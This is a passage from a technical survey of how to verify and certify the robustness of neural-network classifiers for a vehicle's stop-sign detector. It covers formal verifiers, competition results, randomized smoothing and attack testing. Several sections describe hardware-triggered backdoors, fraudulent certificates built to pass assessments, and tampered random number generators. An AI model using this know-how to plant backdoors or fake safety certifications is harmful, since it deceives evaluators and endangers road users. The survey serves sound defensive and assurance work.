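Branch and bound reaches the same result by splitting the problem into cases. If $x_1 \le x_2$, then $h_1$ is 0 and the margin is $x_1 + x_2 - 1$, which is at least 0.6. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_1$ is $x_1 - x_2$ and the margin is $-x_1 + 3x_2 - 1$, which is smallest at $(1.2, 0.8)$, where it equals 0.2. The two cases cover every input, so the minimum over the whole set is exactly 0.2.

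With changes of up to 0.3, the property is false. At $(1.3, 0.7)$, $h_1$ is 0.6 and $h_2$ is 1.0, which gives a margin of −0.2.

| Largest change to each input | Lower bound from intervals | True minimum of the margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Intervals prove the property |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | Linear bounds or case splitting prove it |
| 0.3 | −0.8 | −0.2 | The input (1.3, 0.7) refutes it |

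The linear bound is exact here only because the worst input lies at an end of the line, where the line and the ReLU meet. In a deep network, many neurons have a gap between the line and the true function, and the gaps add up until the bound is too loose to prove the property. The verifier then has to split the problem into cases by whether each undecided neuron is on or off, and 50 such neurons give about $10^{15}$ combinations. Verification is NP-complete even for simple ReLU networks, and every known complete method takes exponential time in the worst case. Verification is often feasible in practice because the verifier computes a bound after each split and stops splitting a branch once its bound is positive.

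Current tools build on these ideas. α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, adjusts the slopes of the straight lines to get the best bound and uses graphics processors to handle many branches at once. NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, borrows a technique from logic solvers. When a combination of neuron states leads to a contradiction, it records a rule that stops the search from trying that combination again. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, tracks sets of possible values as zonotopes, which are shapes that preserve some of the dependence between neurons. Most tools also search for a counterexample before attempting a proof, since a single one is enough to disprove the property.

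### What verifiers can solve

Developers of these tools have compared them every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2025 results. Seven tools completed the evaluation, which had 16 regular benchmarks and 9 in an extended track. A benchmark is a set of related problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit.

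A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, lost 150 for an incorrect answer, and got nothing if it timed out or gave no answer. The organisers scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600. In the regular track it solved 2,575 problems, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples. NeuralSAT solved 2,437 and PyRAT 2,092.

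The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but the number of parameters doesn't reliably indicate how hard a network is to verify. Some networks with up to 67 million parameters had only two inputs. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on how to avoid a collision, have five inputs and 300 neurons each. VGG-16, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values, although some of its problems allowed only a single pixel to change. The benchmark's two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, had fewer than 80,000 parameters because its designers reduced the number of layers to make verification possible. They classified only about 60% of unaltered test pictures correctly.

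Two benchmarks resemble the stop-sign detector. One uses classifiers trained on German traffic signs, with between 0.9 and 1.8 million parameters. They are binarised networks, in which most parameters can only be +1 or −1, a design meant for small on-board computers. The benchmark has only 45 problems, made from three pictures for each of three networks and five sizes of change. The other uses an object detector based on YOLOv2. A detector proposes many boxes that may contain objects, so a single score margin does not describe its answer. The property in this benchmark holds if, under every allowed change, at least one box still reports the right object with enough confidence. However, the benchmark replaces the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and uses pictures of only 52 by 52 pixels.

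The competition's totals depend on how each benchmark was built, so they don't show how often the tools would succeed on ordinary networks. The CIFAR-100 image benchmark, for example, leaves out pictures that a basic method could verify, which makes it harder than a random sample. Several other benchmarks are easier because they use networks trained specifically to be robust or easy to verify. A developer can conclude that tools now handle some medium-sized image networks within minutes, but has to run them on the actual detector to know whether they can handle it.

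The 2026 competition was larger, with 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The traffic-sign and YOLO benchmarks moved into the regular track. α,β-CROWN won again, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. Vibecheck was a newcomer that two researchers at Stony Brook University made in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines most of the established techniques, including linear bounds with adjustable slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

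Konstantin Kaulen entered a deliberately basic tool, SuperSimple, to see how well a non-expert could do. It searches for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds, and stops without splitting if neither gives an answer. It came ninth, ahead of four other tools. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, is also becoming easier to use. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates an interface to it in the 2026 release of MATLAB, a program many engineers already have.

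### Networks inside control loops

A vehicle's behaviour depends on many decisions in a row, each of which changes the situation for the next. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for verifying such sequences of decisions. The verifier starts with a set of possible states of the vehicle, bounds the commands the network could give, and uses the equations of motion to bound the states that could follow. It repeats this for every control step. Any overestimate in one step enlarges the set for the next, so the bounds can grow until they include a crash that could never happen.

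*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes four tools and 12 benchmarks. In the benchmark most similar to the stop-sign vehicle, a neural network controls a car's speed and the car in front suddenly brakes. The network has five layers of 20 neurons and gives a command every tenth of a second. The tools had to prove that, for a range of starting positions and speeds, the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds, over a period of five seconds. All four succeeded, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

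The tools differed more on harder problems. For a drone with twelve state variables, CORA needed 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach almost an hour, while JuliaReach's result was inconclusive. No tool solved the spacecraft docking problem. In a navigation task, CORA took 2.3 seconds to verify a controller trained for robustness and 412 seconds to verify an ordinary one. None of the networks had more than about a thousand neurons or twelve inputs.

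For a pendulum problem, immrax refuted the property that the other three tools proved. Immrax assumed that the controller reacts continuously, whereas the benchmarks specify a controller that updates its command at fixed intervals. Each answer can be correct for the model that the tool used, so a proof about a vehicle applies to the real vehicle only as far as the model describes it accurately.

The controller in the braking benchmark also receives speed and the distance to the other car directly as numbers, with no camera or detector in between, so the proof does not cover an attacker who falsifies the distance. For the stop-sign vehicle, a similar proof could show that the planner brakes in time once it receives a correct report of a sign. Other evidence would have to cover the detector and the camera feed.

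### Incorrect answers and the tolerance dispute

A reader can check a counterexample by running it through the network. There is no comparable check for the answer "proved", and a verifier is a complicated program that can contain errors. VNN-COMP provides some evidence of how often such errors affect the answers. Kaulen and colleagues counted answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, using two rules for validity. The first accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property when the organisers ran it. The second also accepted one that came within 0.000001 of violating the property.

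| Tool | Incorrect or unsupported answers, exact rule | With the tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

SobolBox accounts for most of them because it samples inputs, estimates the range of outputs from the samples, and reports a property as true if that range looks safe. Its developer describes such answers as unsound. They are not proofs, but they may still be useful for finding faults.

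The other differences come largely from a dispute about borderline cases. Different hardware can round numbers differently, and the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They introduced the tolerance so as not to reject these counterexamples, but it can also make a correct proof count as an error. In the small example network, if each input can change by up to 0.2499999, the true minimum of the margin is 0.0000004, which is positive, so a verifier can correctly prove the property. Under the second rule, another tool could still submit the worst input as a counterexample and have it accepted.

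For 2026, Ladner and colleagues adopted a compromise in which a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed set, and the organisers run it with fixed versions of the software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output only comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found it still earns full points, but tools that claimed a proof are not penalised. The organisers' run also involves rounding, so the rule makes borderline verdicts reproducible but does not establish which are mathematically correct.

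The error counts are also a lower limit. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed proof unless somebody produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof passes if no tool finds the bad input. Two benchmarks address this. One encodes logic puzzles with known solutions as neural networks. The other, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary search methods have trouble finding, so any claimed proof points to a fault in the verifier. Since the α,β-CROWN team proposed SoundnessBench, other developers could reasonably want independent tests as well. For a safety case, a developer could run the chosen verifier on problems of this kind and submit the log with the proofs.

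### Proof certificates

A better remedy is to have the verifier produce a certificate, a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates for the verifier Marabou. Each certificate is a tree that reproduces the verifier's case splits, with a short calculation at each leaf showing that the case contains no counterexample.

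The small network with changes of up to 0.2 illustrates this. Suppose some allowed input gave a margin of zero or less. The certificate first records a lemma, that $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ is at least 0.6, so $h_2$ always equals it. The tree then splits on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$. In the branch where $x_1 \ge x_2$, three equations hold:

$$h_1 = x_1 - x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_1 + x_2 - 1, \qquad f = h_2 - 2h_1.$$

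The leaf contains a Farkas vector, a list of one multiplier for each equation, in this case −2, 1 and 1. The checker multiplies each equation by its number and adds the results. The hidden neurons cancel, which leaves $f = -x_1 + 3x_2 - 1$. Since $x_1$ is at most 1.2 and $x_2$ is at least 0.8, $f$ is at least 0.2, which contradicts a margin of zero or less. In the other branch, $h_1 = 0$ replaces the first equation, and the same multipliers give a margin of at least 0.6.

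Farkas's lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever the constraints at a leaf have no solution. Finding them can take the verifier a long time, but the checker only has to multiply, add and confirm that the branches cover every case. How the verifier chose its splits does not affect the check. This kind of check would be particularly helpful for a tool like Vibecheck, since users could rely on a certified answer without reviewing the tool's AI-written code.

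Proof size is the main obstacle. The proof tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and a verifier records many unnecessary lemmas. Isac and colleagues wrote algorithms that trace which lemmas each leaf depends on and delete the rest. Across their benchmarks, the best version cut average proof size by 37% to 82% and checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

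A verifier that produces certificates must also switch off any optimisation that its proof format cannot express, as Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*. One such optimisation is abstraction, which speeds up verification by merging similar neurons and verifying the smaller network that results. They propose a certificate in two parts: a proof that the small network has the property, and a proof that its possible outputs include all those of the original. The work is preliminary, and they leave evaluation for later. VNN-COMP did not require certificates in 2025, though Kaulen and colleagues call this a long-term goal.

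The checker can have faults too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) reports errors in three proof checkers and in five general logic solvers, including the widely used z3. Engineers use such solvers to verify ordinary software. Philipp proposes accepting a solver's answer only if its certificate passes a checker that has its own machine-checked proof of correctness. AI agents wrote these checkers and their proofs, and a person reviewed the specifications. Philipp also found that one solver produced valid proofs about a different problem from the one it was given. A certificate for the stop-sign detector should therefore identify the exact model file and perturbation set, so that a reviewer can confirm that it applies to the network in the car.

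### The ideal network and the one in the car

A certificate of this kind still applies to an ideal network with unlimited-precision arithmetic, but the vehicle's computer rounds after almost every operation. Szász and colleagues show that a proof about the ideal network may not hold for the deployed one, and that an attacker can make the difference between the two as large as desired.

Their basic example is the sum $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$, which equals 1 in ordinary arithmetic. Computers commonly store numbers in 64-bit floating-point form, which keeps 53 significant binary digits. Just above $2^{53}$, this format can represent only every second whole number, so $2^{53} + 1$ rounds to $2^{53}$, and a computer that works from left to right gets 0. If it calculates $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ instead, it gets 1. The order of additions in a neural network depends on the hardware, the software library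 and how many pictures the computer processes at once, and on some systems it can vary from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues used this to build a backdoor triggered by the computer rather than the picture. They added a few neurons to a classifier of handwritten digits, with weights that form such a sum, and the result determined whether the network behaved normally or gave wrong answers. On a graphics processor, one of their networks classified 98.11% of test pictures correctly when it received them ten at a time, and 0.11% when it received them one at a time.

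They then tried ten verifier configurations, including versions of β-CROWN, a component of the tool that wins VNN-COMP. All ten detected the easiest of the backdoors that depend on the order of addition, and four detected a harder one. None detected the hardest one or another backdoor that responds to the precision of the arithmetic. The hardest backdoor did not activate on any of the eight systems they tested, so it is a more theoretical threat. The precision backdoor cut accuracy to 0.11% when the network ran in 32-bit instead of 64-bit arithmetic.

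This attack requires control over the network's parameters, as a malicious supplier would have. The study does not show that proofs about honestly trained networks often fail in practice. Rounding errors in such networks are normally tiny, and a developer can allow for them by proving that the margin stays above a small positive number instead of zero. That precaution does not help against a deliberate backdoor, because the backdoor's effect need not be small. A robustness proof for the ideal network is therefore weak evidence for subclaim 2, that nobody has tampered with the model, and cannot replace a search for backdoors or a record of the model's origin.

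One way to close the gap, though it has drawbacks, is to make the vehicle's computer deterministic, so that it always adds the same numbers in the same order and at the same precision. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are then correct for the deployed network, provided the verifier uses the same order and rounding rules. Finding bounds that hold for every possible order is much harder. They show that obvious shortcuts, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find the smallest possible result, and they suspect that no efficient method exists.

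Fixed-point arithmetic is another option. It stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed step, so additions are exact in any order as long as they do not overflow. Multiplications still need rounding, but the error has a known limit that a verifier can account for. Many small on-board computers already use fixed-point arithmetic. The developer must verify the converted network, because conversion changes the parameters and a proof about the original no longer applies.

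### Small pixel changes and stickers

Even a perfect proof about the deployed network covers only the perturbation set its author specified. In the vision-transformer benchmark, each pixel value can change by up to 1/255 of its full range, which a person would hardly notice. An attacker with a sticker changes a small part of the picture by much more. A black sticker on a white letter can move a pixel value through almost its entire range.

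Increasing $\varepsilon$ until the set includes stickers does not work. If every pixel value can change by half of its range, the set around any picture contains the same uniformly grey picture. The classifier would have to give the grey picture the same label as every starting picture, which is impossible when one shows a stop sign and another shows a speed limit sign. Even at much smaller values of $\varepsilon$, the set contains pictures in which nobody could recognise the sign.

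A developer can describe a sticker more directly by letting the pixels in one patch take any value and keeping the others fixed. Verifiers can handle this kind of set in principle, but an 8 by 8 pixel patch can be in 2,025 positions in a 52 by 52 pixel picture. Each position needs its own proof over 192 free values. Other shapes, several stickers at once, and changes in distance and light multiply the number of proofs. The proofs would also have to cover every pattern on the patch, including patterns that would make a person misread the sign. Subclaim 1 covers only stickers that leave the sign plain to a human driver, and nobody has a formula for that condition.

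Researchers have started to verify networks against more physically realistic changes to their inputs. The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP, which uses indoor scenes, covers camera movements instead of independent changes to pixels. The ranges of movement are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 50 km/h moves almost half a metre between two frames of a camera at 30 frames a second, more than 40,000 times as far.

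Another approach puts a second network, a generator, in front of the classifier. The generator turns a few numbers into a realistic picture, and the verifier checks every combination of those numbers within a range. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses this approach for slanted handwriting, and another uses it for the camera view of an aircraft on a taxiway. The approach could also cover signs with stickers, but the proof would hold only for pictures the generator can produce. The developer would need separate evidence, such as photographs of printed stickers on real signs, that an attacker cannot easily make a sticker outside the generator's range.

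## Statistical guarantees from sampling

Formal verifiers are hard to apply to large networks because they must bound the output for every input in a set. Sampling only requires running the model many times, so it works on networks of any size. Sampling ordinary traffic shows how often the detector fails by chance. Samples of random noise added to a picture can support a guarantee for every small change to that picture, including changes chosen by an attacker.

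### Failure rates in normal use

Suppose the detector misses a fraction $p$ of the stop signs in normal traffic. If testers draw $n$ signs at random from that traffic, the chance that it finds all of them is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which such a perfect result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Running 3,000 tests without a miss supports the claim that the miss rate is below about 0.001, and lowering that limit by a factor of ten takes ten times as many tests.

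A test can also allow for some misses. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a stop-sign recogniser on German public roads. The target is a miss rate of at most 0.002, with 99.99% confidence. On 100,000 test images, the recogniser must miss fewer than 149 signs, although a system exactly at the target would miss 200 on average. With no misses, about 4,600 images would be enough.

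Kläs and colleagues also allow for use outside the tested conditions, for instance when the car crosses into France or the authorities redesign the sign. They assume that the recogniser misses every sign in those conditions, because nobody can test all such inputs. If experts put the share of such inputs at 0.0005, the tests have to support a miss rate of about 0.0015 instead of 0.002. A developer could treat hostile stickers the same way, by assuming that every stickered sign causes a miss, but this works only while the share of signs with hostile stickers stays steady.

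The zero-failure bound does not limit how often the detector fails under attack. Suppose the detector fails in a small region of inputs that contains one normal picture in a million. A set of 3,000 random tests has a 99.7% chance of missing that region. An attacker who has the model's parameters can search for it directly, and every picture inside it will fool the detector. Ruling out a region of this size with 95% confidence would take about three million tests without a failure, and even those tests would not cover signs with stickers on them.

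### Robustness weighted by use

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine test data with evidence about robustness. Their reliability model estimates the chance that a classifier gets the next input in operation wrong. It has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells, each small enough that all its inputs should have the same correct label.
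2. Estimate the share of real inputs that fall in each cell, $\mathrm{Op}_i$. Engineers call this distribution the operational profile.
3. Sample inputs within each cell and estimate the fraction that the classifier gets wrong, $\lambda_i$.
4. Multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the results: $\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i \lambda_i$.

On a simple dataset of points in a square, Dong and colleagues used 62,500 cells and estimated a failure rate of 0.0049, weighting each cell by how common its inputs were. The unweighted average over cells was 0.0030. The weighted estimate was higher because the classifier made most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where inputs were also common.

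The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this procedure is impossible for pictures. Dong and colleagues instead compressed each picture into a few numbers, estimated the operational profile from these numbers, and checked a random sample of small regions around real pictures. They tested this method on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and a docking cage. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, lowered the estimated failure rate.

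They also tested a real ground vehicle that read five kinds of traffic sign, including stop signs. Adversarial training cut its detector's mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. The results suggested that the training may have made the detector less reliable overall, which a developer who looked only at robustness would have missed.

The model makes strong assumptions. The collected data must match real use, and the errors of the individual estimates must be independent. Dong and colleagues admit that independence is hard to justify. Where a cell contains no labelled data, they take the classifier's own majority answer as correct. The biggest problem for a security claim is the assumption that inputs are spread evenly within a cell. If one input in 10,000 in a common cell fools the detector, the cell's estimated reliability is 99.99%, but an attacker will use that one input. The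 estimate therefore supports a claim about chance failures but not subclaim 1, which concerns stickers.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against inputs that an attacker chooses. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the commonly used version of this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The method turns an existing "base" classifier into a smoothed one, which makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise to each, runs the base classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1.

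It works because a small deliberate change only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the votes cannot change much. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the base classifier answers "stop" on a noisy copy. If $p_A$ is above one half, the smoothed classifier still answers "stop" after any change smaller than the certified radius

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

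Here, the size of a change is its Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 gives 0, 0.841 gives 1 and 0.977 gives 2.

Cohen and colleagues prove this by finding the worst base classifier that could have produced the observed $p_A$. Its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the attacker's change. Moving the cloud a distance $d$ towards this boundary lowers the share of "stop" votes to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $r$. The proof does not depend on the network's structure.

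Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the certification procedure estimates it:

1. Run the base classifier on about 100 noisy copies and take the most common answer as the candidate.
2. Run it on a larger, fresh batch and count the votes for the candidate. Using a fresh batch prevents the choice of candidate from biasing the count.
3. Compute a lower bound on $p_A$, usually with 99.9% confidence.
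4. Return the candidate and its radius if the bound is above one half. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and all 1,000 copies in the second batch give "stop". The zero-failure bound applies again, with 0.1% in place of 5%, so $p_A$ is at least $0.001^{1/1000}$, or about 0.993. The standard normal quantile for this bound is 2.46, so the radius is $0.5 \times 2.46 \approx 1.23$. If only 900 copies agree, the bound drops to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.56. The radius grows slowly with more samples, reaching only 1.91 when 100,000 copies all agree.

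The same arithmetic works against attackers here, unlike in the traffic tests, because the defender supplies the randomness. The 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate comes from the noise, so the guarantee holds for any picture the attacker chooses, provided they cannot predict or control that noise.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a car that runs the base network alone has no guarantee. Classifying a picture takes fewer copies than certifying the result. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per picture, during which the car's camera records four or five frames. At that setting the classifier abstained on 12% of ordinary test pictures. An attacker can force more abstentions by pushing the vote close to a tie, even with a change smaller than the certified radius. If the car makes a safety stop when the classifier abstains, the attacker can trigger that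 stop.

### How large a change current systems can withstand

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a system classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated value. Like the share of pictures with a formal proof, it is a cautious estimate of $R$, apart from sampling error, when the perturbation set is a ball of that stated radius.

Smoothing needs a base classifier that can classify noisy pictures. Many recent systems put a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, found that the denoiser's mistakes produce pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on. They retrained the classifier on denoised pictures, choosing noise that made them as hard as possible to classify.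 On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their method outperformed the earlier diffusion-based methods they compared it with.

| Certified radius | Cohen and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues | Pixel values that could each change by half their range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% | 1 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% | 4 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% | 16 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% | 36 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, so the 64% figure could easily be off by nine percentage points in either direction. Even with that margin of error, the improvement since 2019 is large.

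The changes made by stickers are far outside these radii. A sticker covering 10 by 10 pixels of a colour picture affects 300 values. If each changes by half its range, the distance is $0.5\sqrt{300}$, or about 8.7, nearly three times the largest radius in the table.

Lipschitz networks provide certificates without sampling. Their designers limit how fast the scores can change with the input. If the score margin can fall by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a margin of $m$ certifies a radius of $m/L$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that this takes a single run of the network. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the approach to models with billions of parameters, though its comparison of network sizes at radius 1 uses only 400 of the ImageNet classes because of the computation required.

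### Patches and physical transformations

Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues note in *RRISE* (2026) that researchers have extended smoothing to other distance measures, other kinds of noise and image transformations. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies smoothing to poisoned training labels.

To cover a transformation, the defender randomises the transformation itself. For brightness, the smoothed classifier would add the same random number to every pixel value in a copy, instead of separate noise to each. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and the same 0.993 as before, the formula certifies any uniform shift in brightness of up to about a quarter of the full range. Such a shift would be very large if measured as Euclidean noise. The guarantee does not cover non-uniform changes, such as a shadow across half the sign. Rotation is harder to certify because rotating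 a digital image blends neighbouring pixels, and the proof must allow for the resulting errors.

To defend against a sticker, the classifier can instead vote once for each position of a narrow vertical band, seeing only the part of the picture inside the band. If the picture is 52 pixels wide and the bands are 4 pixels wide and wrap around the edge, there are 52 votes. A sticker 8 pixels wide touches at most $8 + 4 - 1 = 11$ bands, so the attacker can change at most 11 votes. Each changed vote can reduce the lead of "stop" by at most two, so if "stop" leads by more than 22 votes, no sticker of that width can change the answer.

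This guarantee requires no random noise. It holds for every patch pattern and position, so the developer avoids the 2,025 separate proofs that a verifier would need for an 8 by 8 patch. But a narrow band shows very little of the sign, so the classifier will often vote wrongly even without an attack. Two separate patches can touch 22 bands, which raises the required lead to more than 44 of the 52 votes. A sticker also covers more pixels as the car approaches, so a certificate for a fixed number of pixels may hold at 80 metres and fail at 20.

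For subclaim 1, a patch certificate matches the real threat more closely than a Euclidean radius does. The developer would still have to extend the certificate from classifying a sign to finding one in a street scene, and show that real stickers stay within the certified width.

### Errors that can void a certificate

The smoothing theorem assumes exact arithmetic. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) presents a classifier that exploits rounding. It takes a number $x$, subtracts 210/255, adds 210/255 back and checks whether the result equals $x$. The check almost always succeeds if $x$ came from adding noise to 210/255, but only 46% of the time if $x$ came from adding noise to zero. The standard procedure therefore certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although the smoothed classifier gives a different answer at zero, which is only 0.82 away.

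Voráček and Hein extended the trick to images and constructed a classifier with a certified radius of 3 on all 1,000 test images they used, even though each has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company that knew the test set could use this to pass an official assessment. They compare the risk to the diesel scandal, in which car makers' software recognised the laboratory test. They also give a corrected procedure that takes almost no extra computation for ordinary digital images. On the normal classifiers they tried, it gave nearly the same certificates as the original procedure, so the danger is mainly deliberate fraud.

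An attacker can also tamper with the noise used in smoothing. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered one bit in every 64 from a common random number generator. This could misstate robustness by a factor of up to 81, and the standard NIST randomness tests did not detect the change at their default settings. A safety case that relies on smoothing should therefore identify the generator and the code, and an independent reviewer should repeat some certifications with a different generator.

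### Conformal prediction and its weakness under attack

Certification is also slow. With 100,000 noisy copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify each ImageNet picture. Park and colleagues calculate that certifying 50,000 pictures this way takes over 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. That may be acceptable in a laboratory, but a car receives a new frame every 33 milliseconds. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula, which makes certification nearly ten times faster but still too slow for a car.

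Other researchers train a substitute that needs less computation and use conformal prediction to bound its error. This method needs a calibration set of pictures on which the developer can measure the error. With 999 calibration pictures, the developer sorts the errors and takes the 990th smallest as the bound. The error on a new picture is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it exceeds the bound at most 1% of the time. This guarantee requires the new picture and the calibration pictures to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely.

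Park and colleagues train a network to predict the vote share $p_A$ from one run on the clean image. They measure how much it overestimates $p_A$ on the calibration set and subtract a safety offset from its predictions. For example, if the network predicts 0.97 and the offset is 0.02, the radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ is $0.5\,\Phi^{-1}(0.95)$, or about 0.82. On their benchmarks, the method used one run per image instead of up to 10,000, and its certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling. The computation saved matched the computation spent on training after about 100,000 images, which a car's camera takes in less than an hour.

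An attacker breaks the exchangeability assumption by choosing the new picture. Suppose the clean picture of a stop sign has a valid certificate and the attacker changes it by less than the certified radius. The smoothed classifier would still classify it as a stop sign. But the car runs the substitute on the altered picture, and the proof does not limit the substitute's errors on pictures an attacker has designed. The same caution applies to the conformal method in NNV, one of the tools in VNN-COMP 2025. Kaulen and colleagues report that the method scales to larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

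In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) repair part of this. The car receives only the altered picture, but the clean picture behind it is still exchangeable with the calibration pictures. They therefore calibrate the substitute to allow for the worst change within a stated radius, and use smoothing to bound how much that change could raise the error rate.

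The method controls the rate of false approvals, in which the substitute accepts an answer that the attacker has changed. To keep this rate below 5% within a radius of 0.14 with $\sigma = 0.5$, the formula requires a calibration rate of $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(0.05) - 0.14/0.5)$, or about 2.7%. For a radius of 1, the required rate is about 0.013%. Reaching that rate would take about 7,500 calibration pictures even with no false approvals, so the method is best suited to small radii.

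At radius 0.14 on ImageNet, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of images with 2,000 runs per image. The substitute certified 56% with 51 runs per image, 50 of them used to choose the answer by vote. When the system used full smoothing on the images the substitute rejected, it certified 72% with an average of 829 runs per image.

The 5% is an average over all inputs and possible calibration sets, as Zargarbashi and colleagues state, and may not hold for a particular class. If stop signs make up 2% of the pictures, the substitute could wrongly approve every attacked stop sign and still meet the target. The developer can avoid this by calibrating on stop signs alone, but that average still allows failures at some signs, and an attacker can choose to put stickers on those.

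## Attack testing of models in the laboratory

Proofs and certificates cover only specified changes to the input, and many stickers are not among them. Testers can look for harmful stickers by attacking the detector. Any sticker that works is a counterexample that others can check. If the testers find none, either the detector is robust or they searched badly.

Robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a classifier gets right under every allowed change, is an estimate of $R$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that a certificate gives a lower bound on this share and an attack gives an upper bound. The two bounds nearly meet for one small network on the RobustBench leaderboard, where 32.24% of pictures are certified and 32.64% are still classified correctly under attack. However, that network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. For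 more accurate networks, the certified bound is often far below the true value, so developers rely heavily on attacks.

### Setting up a test

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) requires a threat model, because a robustness claim without one is often untestable or trivially false. For the stop-sign detector, the attacker's goal is any output that leaves out the stop sign, whether the detector reports nothing or a speed limit. The attacker's capabilities are limited to applying the stickers in the perturbation set.

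White-box testers have full knowledge of the model and can compute how each pixel affects the output. Black-box testers have partial knowledge and may see the scores for each picture they submit, or only the final answer. Testers with no access attack a similar model of their own and try the resulting pictures on the target. Carlini and colleagues advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, and full knowledge is a sensible assumption for any car on sale. A defender may still keep a small secret, such as a key or fresh random numbers, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

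Before they start, the testers also set a budget for the number of search steps, restarts and queries, the computing time, and the hours of human work.

### Gradient search

Testers with full knowledge usually begin with projected gradient descent (PGD). They choose a loss $L(x, y)$, a number that grows as the model moves away from the correct answer $y$, and repeatedly update the picture:

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}_S\big(x_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_i, y))\big).$$

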